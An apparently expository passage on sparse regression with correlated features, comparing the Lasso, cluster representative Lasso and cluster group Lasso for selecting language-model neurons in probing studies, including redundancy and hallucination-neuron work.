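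The theorem also uses the canonical correlations of the labelled sample, which are higher than the true ones when examples are scarce. With 2,000 examples and clusters of ten unrelated Gaussian neurons, the highest of the roughly 1,400 canonical correlations between one active cluster and the rest would be about 0.17. The bound would then be 0.24, so the theorem would still give a guarantee. For five active clusters, any guarantee would require about 20,000 examples. For five active clusters of 100 neurons each, 100,000 examples would not be enough, even if the clusters were truly unrelated.

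### What the cluster bound guarantees

When φ_G² is positive, CGL has an oracle inequality like the Lasso's. If λ is at least twice a certain noise level, then with high probability

(1/n)‖Xu‖² + λ Σᵣ √mᵣ · ‖Xᵣuᵣ‖/√n ≤ 24λ² Σ_A mᵣ / φ_G²

where u is now CGL's error. The right side adds up the sizes of the active clusters, so inactive members of those clusters raise the bound as much as active ones do.

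The published version has ‖uᵣ‖, the error in the coefficients, where this one has ‖Xᵣuᵣ‖/√n, the error in the contribution. The published version can't be right for tight clusters, because as two neurons in a cluster become identical, the error in the difference between their coefficients grows without limit while the right side stays the same. The proof rescales each cluster so that its members are uncorrelated, after which the size of a coefficient vector is the size of a contribution. The correction suits the purpose of clustering, because a cluster's contribution is what the data can still identify when its members are nearly identical.

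CGL therefore can't drop an active cluster whose contribution is large enough. Bühlmann and colleagues add that the conditions of Theorem 4.1 also imply an irrepresentable condition for groups, so CGL is unlikely to select inactive clusters. Lounici, Pontil and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle Inequalities and Optimal Inference under Group Sparsity*, reach similar conclusions for the usual group Lasso. Prediction needs a restricted eigenvalue condition, which is closely related to compatibility. Selecting the right groups needs a stronger limit on correlations and an extra step that discards small coefficients. No method can improve on their rates for every group-sparse problem by more than a logarithmic factor.

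### Comparing the three methods

The cluster representative Lasso (CRL) is a plain Lasso on cluster averages, so the first oracle inequality applies to it, with the constant of the averages in place of φ². Theorem 4.1 isn't needed. The averages can lose signal, however, and this adds a bias to the predictions and extra noise to the regression. Ignoring numerical factors and setting the noise variance to 1, Bühlmann and colleagues give these rates for q clusters of m features each:

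| Method | Squared prediction error | Signal large enough to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | s log p / (nφ²) | coefficient above s√(log p) / (√n φ²) |
| CGL | gm / (nφ_G²) | cluster contribution above g√m / (√n φ_G²) |
| CRL | k log q / (nφ_R²), plus bias | coefficient of the average above k√(log q) / (√n φ_R²) |

Here k is the number of cluster averages with non-zero coefficients, and φ_R² is the constant of the averages. In the CGL row, the signal is a contribution instead of a coefficient, for the reason given above.

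Suppose the 14,336 neurons of a layer form clusters of ten, with correlations of 0.9 within each cluster and none between clusters, and five clusters are active. If each active cluster has one active neuron, the prediction error times n is 431 for the Lasso, 50 for CGL, and 40 for CRL, not counting its bias. If all ten neurons in each active cluster are active, the Lasso's value rises to about 4,800 and the other two stay the same.

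The figure of 431 exaggerates the Lasso's disadvantage. With Bellec's constant, which is 1 in that case, the figure would be 48, about the same as for CGL. *The Benefit of Group Sparsity* (2009) gives a similar break-even point. The group Lasso is better when the active groups' total size is well below log p times the number of active features, and worse when it is well above. For 14,336 neurons, log p is 9.6, so roughly one in ten neurons in the selected clusters has to be active for the group Lasso to break even.

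Clustering has a clearer advantage in screening. If ten neurons in a cluster share an effect equally, CGL can detect the cluster when each coefficient is about 1.7/√n, while the Lasso's bound requires about 1,500/√n. Part of the difference is that CGL has to find only the cluster, while the Lasso has to find all ten neurons.

Bühlmann and colleagues also compared the methods in simulations with 100 examples, 1,000 features, 20 active features and a noise variance of 9. All correlations inside clusters were 0.9. With positive coefficients, the average squared errors on new data, including the noise, were:

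| Where the active features were | CRL | CGL | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten members of two clusters | 10.8 | 15.0 | 11.9 |
| Two of the ten members of ten clusters | 15.6 | 37.1 | 16.2 |
| Both members of ten pairs | 22.5 | 32.0 | 22.5 |
| 15 in one cluster of 30, and five unclustered | 16.7 | 247.5 | 17.1 |
| Five in one cluster of 30, and 15 unclustered | 27.9 | 54.7 | 27.2 |

CRL and the Lasso predicted about equally well, as one would expect if correlation does little harm to prediction. But for a given number of selected features, CRL found more of the active ones than the Lasso in all five settings. CGL found more than the Lasso in the first three settings but fewer in the last two, and in the fourth it had severe trouble finding them at all.

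Bühlmann and colleagues attribute CGL's weak predictions to inactive members of active clusters. That fits the second row, but probably not the fourth, where half of the cluster was active and CGL's error was about as large as the variance of the outcome. A more likely cause of that error is the penalty's factor of √m, which penalizes the cluster of 30 about 5.5 times as heavily as a single feature for a contribution of the same size. An unclustered feature with a chance correlation of only 0.18 with the outcome could therefore enter the probe before the cluster, and with 100 examples about 70 of the inactive features would have a correlation at least that large. *The Benefit of Group Sparsity* reports that without the factor, the group Lasso favours large groups and can miss signal in small ones. Clustering neurons by correlation is likely to produce a few large clusters and many single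 neurons, so CGL has a serious problem with or without the factor.

The theory and simulations suggest using the plain Lasso when prediction is the goal or when large, loose clusters contain few active features. CGL is best when clusters are of similar size, much smaller than the sample size, and mostly active. CRL is best when clusters are tight, and it can handle clusters larger than the sample size. If each cluster has at most one active member, CRL doesn't need the clusters to be nearly uncorrelated, provided the cluster averages aren't close to linearly dependent.

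### When the clusters are not separate

If the threshold is too high, the merging procedure can leave three linearly dependent features separate, and φ_G² can then be zero. In the six-neuron example, neuron 3 is the scaled sum of two independent neurons, 1 and 2, and a threshold of 0.75 leaves all three separate. Neuron 1 equals √2 times neuron 3, minus neuron 2. The absolute values of these weights add up to 2.41, which is small enough for the combination to lie inside the cone. So φ_G² is zero even if neuron 1 is the only active neuron, and more data would not make it positive. For one active cluster among clusters of equal size, Theorem 4.1 would require a threshold below 1/3, at which the procedure would have merged all three neurons.

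Lowering the threshold eventually stops helping, because the clusters become so large that their canonical correlation in the sample is 1 even if their neurons are unrelated. With 2,000 examples, this happens for any two clusters that each have 1,001 linearly independent neurons. Merging them produces a larger cluster, which is more likely to have the same problem with the next one.

Real data can be far from meeting the requirements of Theorem 4.1. In the gene-expression data, even the best partition had a canonical correlation of about 0.97 between two clusters. The automatic rule stopped after fewer than 200 merges, which left more than 800 clusters. The theorem might still apply if the active clusters were well separated from the others, but there is no reason in the data to expect that.

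The methods still had some success on these data. Bühlmann and colleagues simulated outcomes from ten active genes, so they knew the right answer. When they drew the active genes from the largest clusters and kept the noise low, CRL and CGL found substantially more of them than the Lasso for the same number of selected genes. When the active genes were one random gene and the nine genes most correlated with it, the three methods performed about equally well. These results support the view that the theorem's conditions are much stricter than necessary, though the first setting favours clustering by design.

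Wrong clusters can be worse than no clusters. If a clustering splits the ten neurons with correlations of 0.9 into two clusters of five, the canonical correlation between the halves is 0.978, because averages of five near-copies resemble each other more than single copies do. The constant is 0.04, compared with 0.11 for separate neurons and 1 for the correct cluster. It could still be possible to detect from the data that something in the ten matters, but it would be very hard to determine which half.

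CRL seems less sensitive to errors that leave much of each cluster intact. In another simulation, Bühlmann and colleagues had five true clusters of 200 features and built five wrong ones, each with half of a true cluster and 100 features drawn at random from the rest. CRL still predicted fairly well, although it selected too many clusters. On the gene data, ordinary hierarchical clustering left one very large cluster, which raised CRL's prediction error to 39.0, compared with 2.5 after clustering by canonical correlation.

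They suggest using the coarsest clustering whose cross-validated predictions are close to the best available, and always including the plain Lasso in the comparison. This should detect a clustering whose averages have lost the signal, as in the gene data. It would not detect the split into two clusters of five, because either half predicts almost as well as the other. To find that split, a researcher has to check the canonical correlations between the selected clusters and the rest.

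### Yes-or-no labels

All these results are for squared error, while most probes use the logistic loss. Kwémou proves similar bounds for the logistic Lasso and group Lasso: a slow-rate bound that needs no condition on the correlations, and a fast-rate bound that needs a restricted eigenvalue condition. If that condition holds, the sparse coefficient vector that produced the label probabilities is unique, as it is with squared error.

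However, the group version doesn't help with tight clusters as it stands, because its penalty and eigenvalue condition use the size of the coefficients in each group instead of the size of the group's contribution. If two neurons in a group have a correlation of 0.99, coefficients of 0.71 and −0.71 have a squared size of 1, but the variance of their contribution is only 0.01. The squared eigenvalue is then at most 0.01, however well separated the groups are.

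Rescaling each cluster so that its members are uncorrelated fixes this, and turns the usual penalty into the one CGL uses. Kwémou's theorem then applies to the rescaled features, but only if their values are bounded. Rescaling multiplies the tiny difference between two nearly identical neurons until it has a variance of 1. If the neurons differ on only a few examples, the rescaled difference will be very large on those examples.

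Kwémou's fast bound also requires the true log-odds of a "yes" to stay within fixed limits, and it weakens as those limits widen. Logistic regression gives an example a weight of 0.25 at even odds but 0.0066 at log-odds of 5, where it carries about 38 times less information about the coefficients. Many concepts that researchers probe for, such as whether a text is in French, have labels that are almost never in doubt. Their true log-odds are extremely large, so the bound guarantees very little. The bound is more useful for uncertain labels, such as whether a model will answer a question correctly.

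## How a cluster can hide an active feature

If clusters are well separated, we can tell from the data which ones contribute to the label. But the cluster representative Lasso (CRL) uses only each cluster's average, which can leave out most of an active member's contribution. The cluster group Lasso (CGL) avoids this problem by keeping a coefficient for every member, but it works poorly for some of the strongest clusters.

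### What a cluster average measures

Take a cluster of m standardised features in which every pair has correlation ρ, and suppose that none of them is correlated with any feature outside the cluster. The average x̄ has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/m, and its covariance with each member is the same number. Its covariance with the label is therefore that number times the sum of the members' coefficients. Dividing by the variance gives the coefficient of the average:

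γ = Σⱼ βⱼ

The average misses the difference between the cluster's true contribution and γx̄:

Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ − γx̄ = Σⱼ (βⱼ − β̄)xⱼ

where β̄ is the mean of the coefficients. The weights on the right add up to zero, so anything the members share cancels out. The variance of what remains is the lost signal:

(1 − ρ) Σⱼ (βⱼ − β̄)²

For a regression on averages, this is extra noise. The loss is small if the members are nearly identical or if their coefficients are. Here are four cases with ten members and ρ = 0.9:

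| Non-zero coefficients | Coefficient of the average | Signal variance | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0 |
| One of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 and −1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| 2 and −2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In each of the first three rows, the coefficients add up to 1, so the average retains a signal variance of 0.91. The first row is the best case for CRL, because ten effects that might each be too weak to detect combine into one strong effect. In the last row, the coefficients cancel and CRL loses the entire signal, so more data would not help it find the cluster.

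When the active feature's own variation matters, a larger cluster doesn't help. With one active coefficient of 1, the loss is (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/m). At ρ = 0.9, this rises from 0.09 for m = 10 towards 0.1 as the cluster grows. Bühlmann and colleagues also analyse a cluster in which one feature is active and the others are copies of it with independent noise. Averaging over more of these features reduces the noise. If the noise has variance 0.25, the average of ten features loses about 2% of the signal, and the average of 200 loses about 0.1%. The two kinds of cluster can have similar internal correlations, so a researcher can't tell from a high correlation alone whether averaging over more neurons will help.

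Averaging also works well when the label depends on a hidden variable and every member is an equally noisy copy of it. Faletto and Bien show that equal weights are then optimal, but not when some copies are much noisier than others. In one of their simulations, a cluster had five copies with a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden variable and ten with a correlation of 0.5. If the errors in the copies are independent, a plain average of the 15 standardised copies leaves 8.6% of the hidden variable's variance unexplained. The best weights leave 3.9% unexplained, and averaging only the five strong copies leaves 4.5%. CRL predicted worse than all three versions of their method, partly because it uses equal weights and partly because it selected more irrelevant features.

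The version that weights members by selection frequency predicted best. It can also give a member zero weight, which helps when the clustering puts an irrelevant feature in the cluster. But selection frequencies are never negative, so these weights don't help when two active members have opposite coefficients.

### Coefficients that cancel

Opposite coefficients can easily arise in a language model. Suppose a cluster contains a neuron that fires for any person and another that fires only for politicians, and the concept is "a person who is not a politician". The right probe adds the first neuron and subtracts the second. If each neuron is either 0 or 1, their average is 1 for politicians, ½ for other people and 0 for everything else. The probe should find the examples at ½, but no single threshold on the average can separate them from the rest.

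When features in a tight cluster have opposite coefficients, their effects nearly cancel, which leaves a weak signal for any method. At a correlation of 0.9, coefficients of 2 and −2 give a signal variance of 0.8, while 2 and 2 would give 15.2. The plain Lasso can find the opposite pair, but its penalty shrinks each coefficient by 5λ, compared with λ/2 for an uncorrelated feature. In Bühlmann and colleagues' simulations of exact cancellation, the plain Lasso had a clear advantage over CRL only when the coefficients were as large as 2.

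A loose cluster can hide a much stronger signal. In the earlier six-neuron example, canonical correlation grouped neurons 1, 2 and 3 because neuron 3's activation is 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the uncorrelated activations of neurons 1 and 2. The label happened to depend on the same combination, so the average of the three neurons kept 99% of the cluster's signal. If the cluster's contribution to the label were 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂ instead, it would have the same variance, but the average would keep less than 1% of the signal.

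At λ = 0.2, CRL drops the cluster, CGL keeps it, and the plain Lasso selects exactly the two active neurons. A single average can't represent a cluster whose members vary in two independent directions, and merging by canonical correlation can produce such clusters. This is a good reason to use CRL only on clusters whose members are all strongly correlated with one another.

Chevalier and colleagues give conditions that rule out cancellation. They assume that cluster averages are uncorrelated with one another, and that no two features in the same cluster are negatively correlated or have coefficients of opposite sign. Under these conditions, a cluster's average has a non-zero coefficient exactly when the cluster contains an active feature. They derive this from a result by Bühlmann and colleagues.

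That last assumption is too weak. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 form a cluster with a correlation of 0.5, and neuron 3, in a cluster by itself, has a correlation of 0.3 with neuron 1 and −0.3 with neuron 2. The average of neurons 1 and 2 is uncorrelated with neuron 3. But if the label equals neuron 1, a regression on the two clusters gives neuron 3 a coefficient of 0.3, although neuron 3 is inactive. The result holds if every feature is uncorrelated with every feature in other clusters. In this example, the canonical correlation between the two clusters is 0.6, so a researcher who computed it would notice the problem.

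### Members that cancel

Features in a cluster can also nearly cancel when averaged, if they move in opposite directions. Clustering by canonical correlation ignores signs, since a feature and its negative carry the same information. Ordinary clustering by the absolute value of the correlation ignores them too. A cluster can therefore contain such features, as Shah and Samworth (2013) point out in *Discussion of ‘Correlated variables in regression’*.

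Shah and Samworth modified the 2013 simulations so that half the members of each cluster of ten had a correlation of −0.9 with the other half. They also reversed the signs of the matching coefficients, which left the distribution of the signal unchanged. CRL then selected features hardly better than chance, because the members of each cluster nearly cancelled out when averaged. The average's calculated variance fell from 0.91 to 0.01, and its correlation with each member fell from 0.95 to 0.1. When Shah and Samworth weakened the correlations to 0.6 and −0.6, CRL did better but still trailed the other methods.

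They consider this more serious in some ways than opposite coefficients in a positively correlated cluster, because the signal can be strong. If two features have a correlation of −0.9 and coefficients of 1 and −1, the signal has a variance of 3.8, and averaging the features removes all of it.

Their solution is to compute the scalar product of two clusters' averages whenever the procedure merges them and, if it is negative, multiply every feature in one of the clusters by −1. In the example with two features, this changes the correlation to 0.9 and both coefficients to 1, so the average keeps all of the signal. The correction greatly improved CRL in their simulations. With it, reversing the sign of a feature at the start no longer changes the size of the estimated coefficients.

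In *Rejoinder*, Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues (2013) call the sign correction promising but question how realistic the simulated correlations are. For language models, how realistic they are depends on the kind of feature. Coordinates of the residual stream can be positive or negative, so strong negative correlations are possible. Sparse-autoencoder latents are never negative and are usually zero, which rules them out. If two latents each fire on a share p of the inputs, their correlation can't be below −p/(1 − p), or about −0.01 when p is 1%. The sign correction is easy to apply, so there is little reason to leave it out when clustering neurons or coordinates.

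### Why CGL can miss a strong cluster

CGL doesn't lose signal to averaging, but it did worse than CRL in most of the 2013 simulations, which surprised Shah and Samworth. Their explanation starts from the penalty. For a cluster of m features with correlation ρ between every pair, it is proportional to

√m · √[ m(ρm + 1 − ρ)β̄² + (1 − ρ) Σⱼ (βⱼ − β̄)² ]

When ρ is near 1, the first term is much larger than the second unless the coefficients nearly cancel. Suppose ten coefficients have equal absolute values and their squares sum to 1. At ρ = 0.9, the CGL penalty is 9.5 if they all have the same sign and 1.0 if half are positive and half negative. The standard group penalty, √m times the length of the coefficient vector, is 3.2 in both cases. Shah and Samworth argue that a penalised regression can't recover coefficients whose penalty is very high, so CGL does badly when the coefficients in a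 tight cluster have the same sign.

The two sets of coefficients in this comparison produce signals of very different sizes. When the signals are equal in size, as in the earlier example of two near-copies, the CGL penalty is the same whether or not the coefficients agree, but the standard penalty is much lower when they do. The standard penalty therefore favours signals that the cluster's members share, and most of the simulations had such signals.

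Shah and Samworth also show that the standard penalty acts much like CRL. Once a cluster is in the model, the penalty has the same effect on its coefficients as a squared penalty of some strength μ. It multiplies the mean of the unpenalised coefficients by

(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ + μ)

and the deviations from that mean by

(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + μ)

With ten members, ρ = 0.9 and μ = 1, these factors are 0.90 and 0.09, so the coefficients come out nearly equal, as if the researcher had used the average. In the simulations, the standard penalty did at least as well as CGL in every setting except one, where every member of two clusters was active and half of the coefficients were negative. Unlike CRL, it also worked with negatively correlated members, because it doesn't average them.

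These results weaken the earlier case for CGL's penalty, which was that selection shouldn't depend on how a researcher rescales or recombines the features inside a cluster. In the rejoinder, Bühlmann and colleagues accept that this property has a drawback, and add that the property may matter less than they had thought because recombining the features also changes the clustering step. They call the standard penalty a very worthwhile option, though they are unsure how far the findings generalise. For clusters of neurons, the standard penalty looks like the better default if the researcher expects members to have similar effects, and CGL looks better if the differences between them may matter.

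### How the methods predicted

Bühlmann and colleagues repeated each of their main simulations, in which 20 of 1,000 features were active, 50 times. They used three designs, with no correlation between clusters:

- In the block design, the features formed 100 clusters of ten.
- In the single-block design, 30 features formed one cluster and the other 970 were unclustered.
- In the paired design, the features formed 500 pairs.

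In the first two designs, the active coefficients were 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.0, in random order. The errors given earlier are for positive coefficients. The researchers also ran versions in which they reversed the signs of a random half. With a noise variance of 9, the average squared errors on new data were as follows, alongside the approximate variance of the signal before and after the change:

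| Where the active features were | Signal variance, before | Signal variance, after | CRL | CGL | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten members of two clusters | 205 | 19 | 13.1 | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| Two of the ten members of ten clusters | 48 | 28 | 15.4 | 24.3 | 15.3 |
| 15 in one cluster of 30, and five unclustered | 234 | 18 | 15.5 | 21.4 | 15.0 |
| Five in one cluster of 30, and 15 unclustered | 48 | 28 | 22.2 | 31.6 | 21.9 |

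Bühlmann and colleagues conclude that the sign changes did not harm CRL's predictions and improved CGL's. This is nearly right in absolute terms. CGL's error in the third row was 247.5 before the change. But the sign changes also removed most of the signal, so there was much less signal for either method to miss.

After the sign changes, CRL's error beyond the noise rose from about 1% to 21% of the signal in the first row, and from 3% to 36% in the third. The Lasso's rose almost as much, to 19% and 34%. Only CGL improved in the third row, from missing nearly all of the signal to missing about 69% of it. In the first row, the formula for lost signal predicts that averaging adds about 2.7 to CRL's error, roughly two-thirds of the error beyond the noise. Cancellation therefore hurt CRL, but it also made the problem about as hard for the plain Lasso.

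With a noise variance of 144, the differences mostly disappeared. CRL's error was within three points of the Lasso's in all but one setting, where every member of two clusters was active with a positive coefficient. In that setting, CRL's error was 161.7, compared with 168.5 for the Lasso and 206.2 for CGL. CGL again did worst with 15 positive coefficients in the cluster of 30, where its error was 384.8, compared with about 174 for the other two methods.

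The gene-expression design used real measurements from the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* and simulated labels. In the first version, the ten active genes were a random gene and the nine genes most correlated with it, each with a coefficient of 1. In the second, the researchers drew one active gene from each of the five largest clusters found by canonical correlation and one from each of the five largest found by ordinary clustering.

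At the lower noise level, the prediction errors in the first version were 2.5 for CRL, 2.4 for CGL and 2.5 for the Lasso. In the second they were 3.0, 3.1 and 3.0. These similar errors are reassuring about the cluster averages, because real genes don't have equal correlations or neatly separated clusters. But they give no reason to cluster to improve prediction.

### How the methods screened

The benefit of clustering was clearer for screening. CRL was still better than the Lasso at finding active features when the coefficients had mixed signs, as it was with the positive coefficients described earlier. In the block design, CGL also kept its advantage over the Lasso with mixed signs.

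Clustering helped most when many members of a cluster were active, partly because of how the methods work. If 20 active features make up two whole clusters of ten, selecting those two clusters gives exactly the right features. But if the 20 are spread across ten clusters, two in each, finding them all by selecting whole clusters means selecting at least 100 features, at least 80 of them inactive.

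The paired design favours clustering even more directly. In each of ten active pairs, one feature had a coefficient of 2 and the other had a coefficient of about 0.14 at the lower noise level. Bühlmann and colleagues chose the smaller coefficient because the Lasso would typically miss a feature that weak. CRL and CGL found more of these weak features, but only because they select both members of a pair. They would have selected the weak feature just as readily if its coefficient had been zero.

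Clustering usually helped screening, but the evidence is strongest where the researchers placed the active features to match the clusters. On the gene data, clustering helped only when the active genes came from the largest clusters, and the improvement was generally smaller than in the artificial designs.

### When the clusters are wrong

In Bühlmann and colleagues' earlier test with deliberately wrong clusters, CRL still predicted fairly well but selected too many clusters. Each feature in that test was a noisy copy of one of five independent hidden variables.

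Some arithmetic explains both results. A wrong cluster has 100 features from its main hidden variable, plus about 20 from each of the five hidden variables, including the main one. Its average is roughly 0.6 times the main variable plus 0.1 times each of the others. The five averages together are still enough to reconstruct all five hidden variables, so predictions are almost as accurate. But if the label is the sum of the first three hidden variables, the coefficients of the five averages are about 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, −0.6 and −0.6. The last two clusters have nonzero coefficients only to cancel the fourth and fifth variables mixed into the first three averages.

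That is a serious failure if the goal is to identify features. The test also seems to have been lenient for prediction, since there were as many averages as hidden variables. The researchers showed only one simulated dataset for each of four arrangements of the coefficients, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

Ordinary clustering did much more damage on the gene data, where it left one very large cluster. In a simple case, where a large cluster merges 50 unrelated groups of ten equally correlated features, its average explains only 2% of the variance of any one group's average. Selecting the cluster would also add 500 features to the list of candidates, and the cluster is too large for CGL.

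The increase in error depended on which genes were active. The rise in CRL's error from 2.5 to 39.0, mentioned earlier, occurred when the active genes were one gene and its closest correlates. When they came from several large clusters, the error rose from 3.0 to 7.1, and only from 14.8 to 15.5 at the higher noise level. In the artificial designs, the two clustering methods produced essentially the same clusters. Good results on artificial data are therefore weak evidence that a clustering rule will work on real activations, and a researcher should check the cluster sizes before fitting anything.

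### Comparing predictions with the plain Lasso

Bühlmann and colleagues recommend choosing the coarsest clustering that still predicts well in cross-validation, with the plain Lasso among the candidates. In their simulation with exact cancellation, this rule correctly selects the plain Lasso over both the true and the wrong clusters.

The comparison can detect smaller losses when there are more held-out examples. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the Lasso has estimated its coefficients almost perfectly, and CRL's only error is the signal lost to averaging. With n held-out examples, the difference between the two methods' errors then reaches two standard errors when the lost signal is about 16/n. This threshold is 0.008 for 2,000 examples, so even the 0.09 lost with one active member would be clearly detectable. For 100 examples the threshold is 0.16, so the comparison could easily miss a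 loss of 0.09.

Similar prediction errors are much less informative than different ones. In the rejoinder, Bühlmann and colleagues say they included prediction in the study to see whether it would indicate how well a method screens, and that it mostly did not. They also conclude that cross-validation isn't good enough for choosing how fine the clusters should be. A researcher can therefore use cross-validation to reject a clustering whose averages have lost signal, but not to confirm that the selected clusters are the right ones.

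The comparison can also fail when both methods miss the same feature. With 2,000 examples and 14,336 neurons, λ must be about 0.2 to exclude most chance correlations. At that value, the plain Lasso drops two neurons with a correlation of 0.9 if their coefficients are 0.9 and −0.9. CRL misses them too, so the two methods have similar prediction errors even though the pair contributes a signal variance of 0.16. Cross-validation may choose a smaller λ that includes the pair, but that λ usually lets in many inactive neurons as well.

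CGL should do better here. In a cluster of ten, the pair's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.40, while an inactive cluster of that size would rarely reach 0.16 by chance. CGL is therefore worth including in the comparison when the clusters are small, even though it is often the worst of the three at prediction. A cluster that CGL selects but CRL does not is a good place to look for active members with opposite effects.

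## What correlation does to neuron selection in language models

In the simulations, the researchers chose the active features themselves, so they could count how many each method found. In a language model, nobody knows which neurons a method should find, so studies of real models instead measure how strongly the neurons are correlated and how much a selection changes when the data or the method changes.

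### Keeping one neuron per cluster

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues already clustered language-model neurons by correlation in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), using BERT and XLNet, to find out how many neurons a classifier could do without. They treated each of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output as a neuron, so the clusters depend on the choice of axes. This gave 9,984 neurons in total, including the embedding layer.

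They used ordinary hierarchical clustering with average linkage. They kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained new classifiers on the neurons that were left. Four of their eleven tasks involved labelling words, for example by part of speech, and seven involved whole sentences. These are the averages for BERT:

| Largest merging distance | Equivalent correlation | Neurons left | Average score |
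|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | – | 9,984 | 88.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 8,072 | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 4,935 | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,800 | 88.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1,488 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 659 | 72.5% |

Clustering correlated neurons at a distance of 0.7 allowed 85% of BERT's neurons to be removed with almost no loss in performance. The 92% reduction reported for XLNet is an average over only the four word-labelling tasks. Over all eleven tasks, XLNet's reduction is also about 85%.

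A distance threshold of 0.7 lets two clusters merge when the average correlation between their members is only 0.3, so these figures don't mean that 85% of the neurons are near-copies of others. At a correlation threshold of 0.9, clustering removed just 19% of BERT's neurons.

Much of the redundancy was between neighbouring layers. At a distance of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters had all their members in the same layer or in adjacent ones. At 0.7, clustering left about 790 neurons in BERT and 830 in XLNet for the word-labelling tasks, close to the 768 in a single layer. This would make sense if many clusters grouped the same coordinate across layers.

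Dalvi and colleagues then combined clustering with feature selection:

1. Find the lowest layer that predicts nearly as well as all the layers together, and discard the layers above it.
2. Cluster the remaining neurons and keep a random one from each cluster.
3. Rank these with an elastic-net probe, and keep the smallest set that still predicts nearly as well.

They also ran the ranking on all 9,984 neurons, without the first two steps. The two procedures allowed slightly different losses of accuracy, but their final scores were close:

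| Model and type of task | Neurons, ranking only | Score | Neurons, all three steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labelling words | 425 | 91.9% | 425 | 92.0% |
| XLNet, labelling words | 480 | 92.4% | 400 | 92.2% |
| BERT, whole sentences | 130 | 84.6% | 90 | 84.0% |
| XLNet, whole sentences | 153 | 84.1% | 150 | 84.0% |

Clustering first made little difference to how many neurons a classifier needed. Its main benefit here was leaving fewer candidates to rank.

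None of this identifies the features behind a task, because we can't tell from accuracy which member of a cluster the model uses, or whether it uses any of them. Accuracy is also easy to preserve here. BERT's sixth layer alone, with 768 neurons, scored 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging, compared with 95.2% for all the layers together, so it isn't surprising that 790 neurons from across the network did about as well.

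### How far ranking methods agree

If correlation makes selection arbitrary, different methods should select different neurons. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six ranking methods on BERT and two related models. They took each method's top 10, 30 and 50 neurons for a concept and measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one.

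They report that the best methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but this is true only of the most similar pairs. The elastic net shared up to 66% with a ranking by difference in class averages and up to 64% with the Lasso. The Lasso's overlap score with the other methods averaged 0.24, which means sharing about 39% of the neurons if the lists are the same length. A probe with only a squared penalty shared at most 29% with any other method. Random lists had an average overlap score of 0.02, so all of the methods were detecting some signal.

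Agreement was often worse in the last layer. Fan and colleagues also scored each method by how well its list matched a combined ranking. The Lasso's score fell from 0.55 in BERT's sixth layer to 0.40 in its twelfth, and from 0.47 to 0.27 in the multilingual model XLM-R, where the squared-penalty probe's score rose slightly. Fan and colleagues suggest that neurons in the last layers are highly correlated, which would affect the Lasso most because it tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group. This may affect the grammaticality neurons that Wang and colleagues found with a Lasso, since these were concentrated in the last layer, though in different models.

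Ranking neurons by class averages agreed best with the other methods overall. It scores each neuron separately, so two neurons with nearly identical activations get nearly the same score and neither displaces the other. This makes the ranking more stable, but it can also fill a short list with neurons that carry the same signal. Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are correct, because they all use the same activations and can pick the same neurons that merely correlate with the concept.

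Fan and colleagues give another reason to distrust accuracy as a test. Classifiers trained on 100 random neurons from a BERT layer recognised parts of speech with 92% accuracy on average, compared with 95–98% for neurons chosen by four of the ranking methods.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

The most detailed evidence on correlation comes from work on hallucination, which is when a model states something false as if it were true. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than one in 1,000 feedforward neurons are enough to predict it. They selected the neurons like this:

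1. Sample ten answers to each of many trivia questions from the dataset TriviaQA. Keep 1,000 questions that the model always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers incorrectly.
2. For each neuron, divide the length of the vector it adds to its layer's output by the length of the whole output. Average this ratio over the tokens that state the answer, and separately over the other tokens.
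3. Fit a logistic regression with an absolute-value penalty to separate false answers from true answers and from the other tokens.
4. Call the neurons with positive coefficients H-neurons.

The method was tested on six models. For Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the selected neurons was 76.9% accurate on TriviaQA, compared with 62.0% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. Without retraining, it also beat random neurons on biomedical questions from BioASQ (71.0% against 56.0%) and on web questions from NQ-Open (70.7% against 59.7%). The method failed in one case, on questions about things that don't exist, where the probe on Llama-3.1-8B's selected neurons was 43.1% accurate, compared with 50.6% for random neurons.

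As with the grammaticality neurons, beating random neurons doesn't show that these are the only good ones or that a second fit would select them again.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* by adapting the procedure for Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B, which each have 348,160 feedforward neurons. They started with 2,000 questions from each of three datasets and kept those whose ten sampled answers were all correct or all wrong. They counted refusals as wrong, so their probes may partly detect refusals instead of invented answers.

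| Model | Dataset | Neurons selected | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 71.2% |
| Gemma | BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 91.6% |
| Gemma | NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 62.9% |
| MedGemma | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.735 | 65.8% |
| MedGemma | BioASQ | 7 | 0.955 | 88.5% |
| MedGemma | NQ-Open | 2 | 0.612 | 53.2% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. A handful of neurons could predict errors well on BioASQ, moderately well on TriviaQA, and poorly on NQ-Open.

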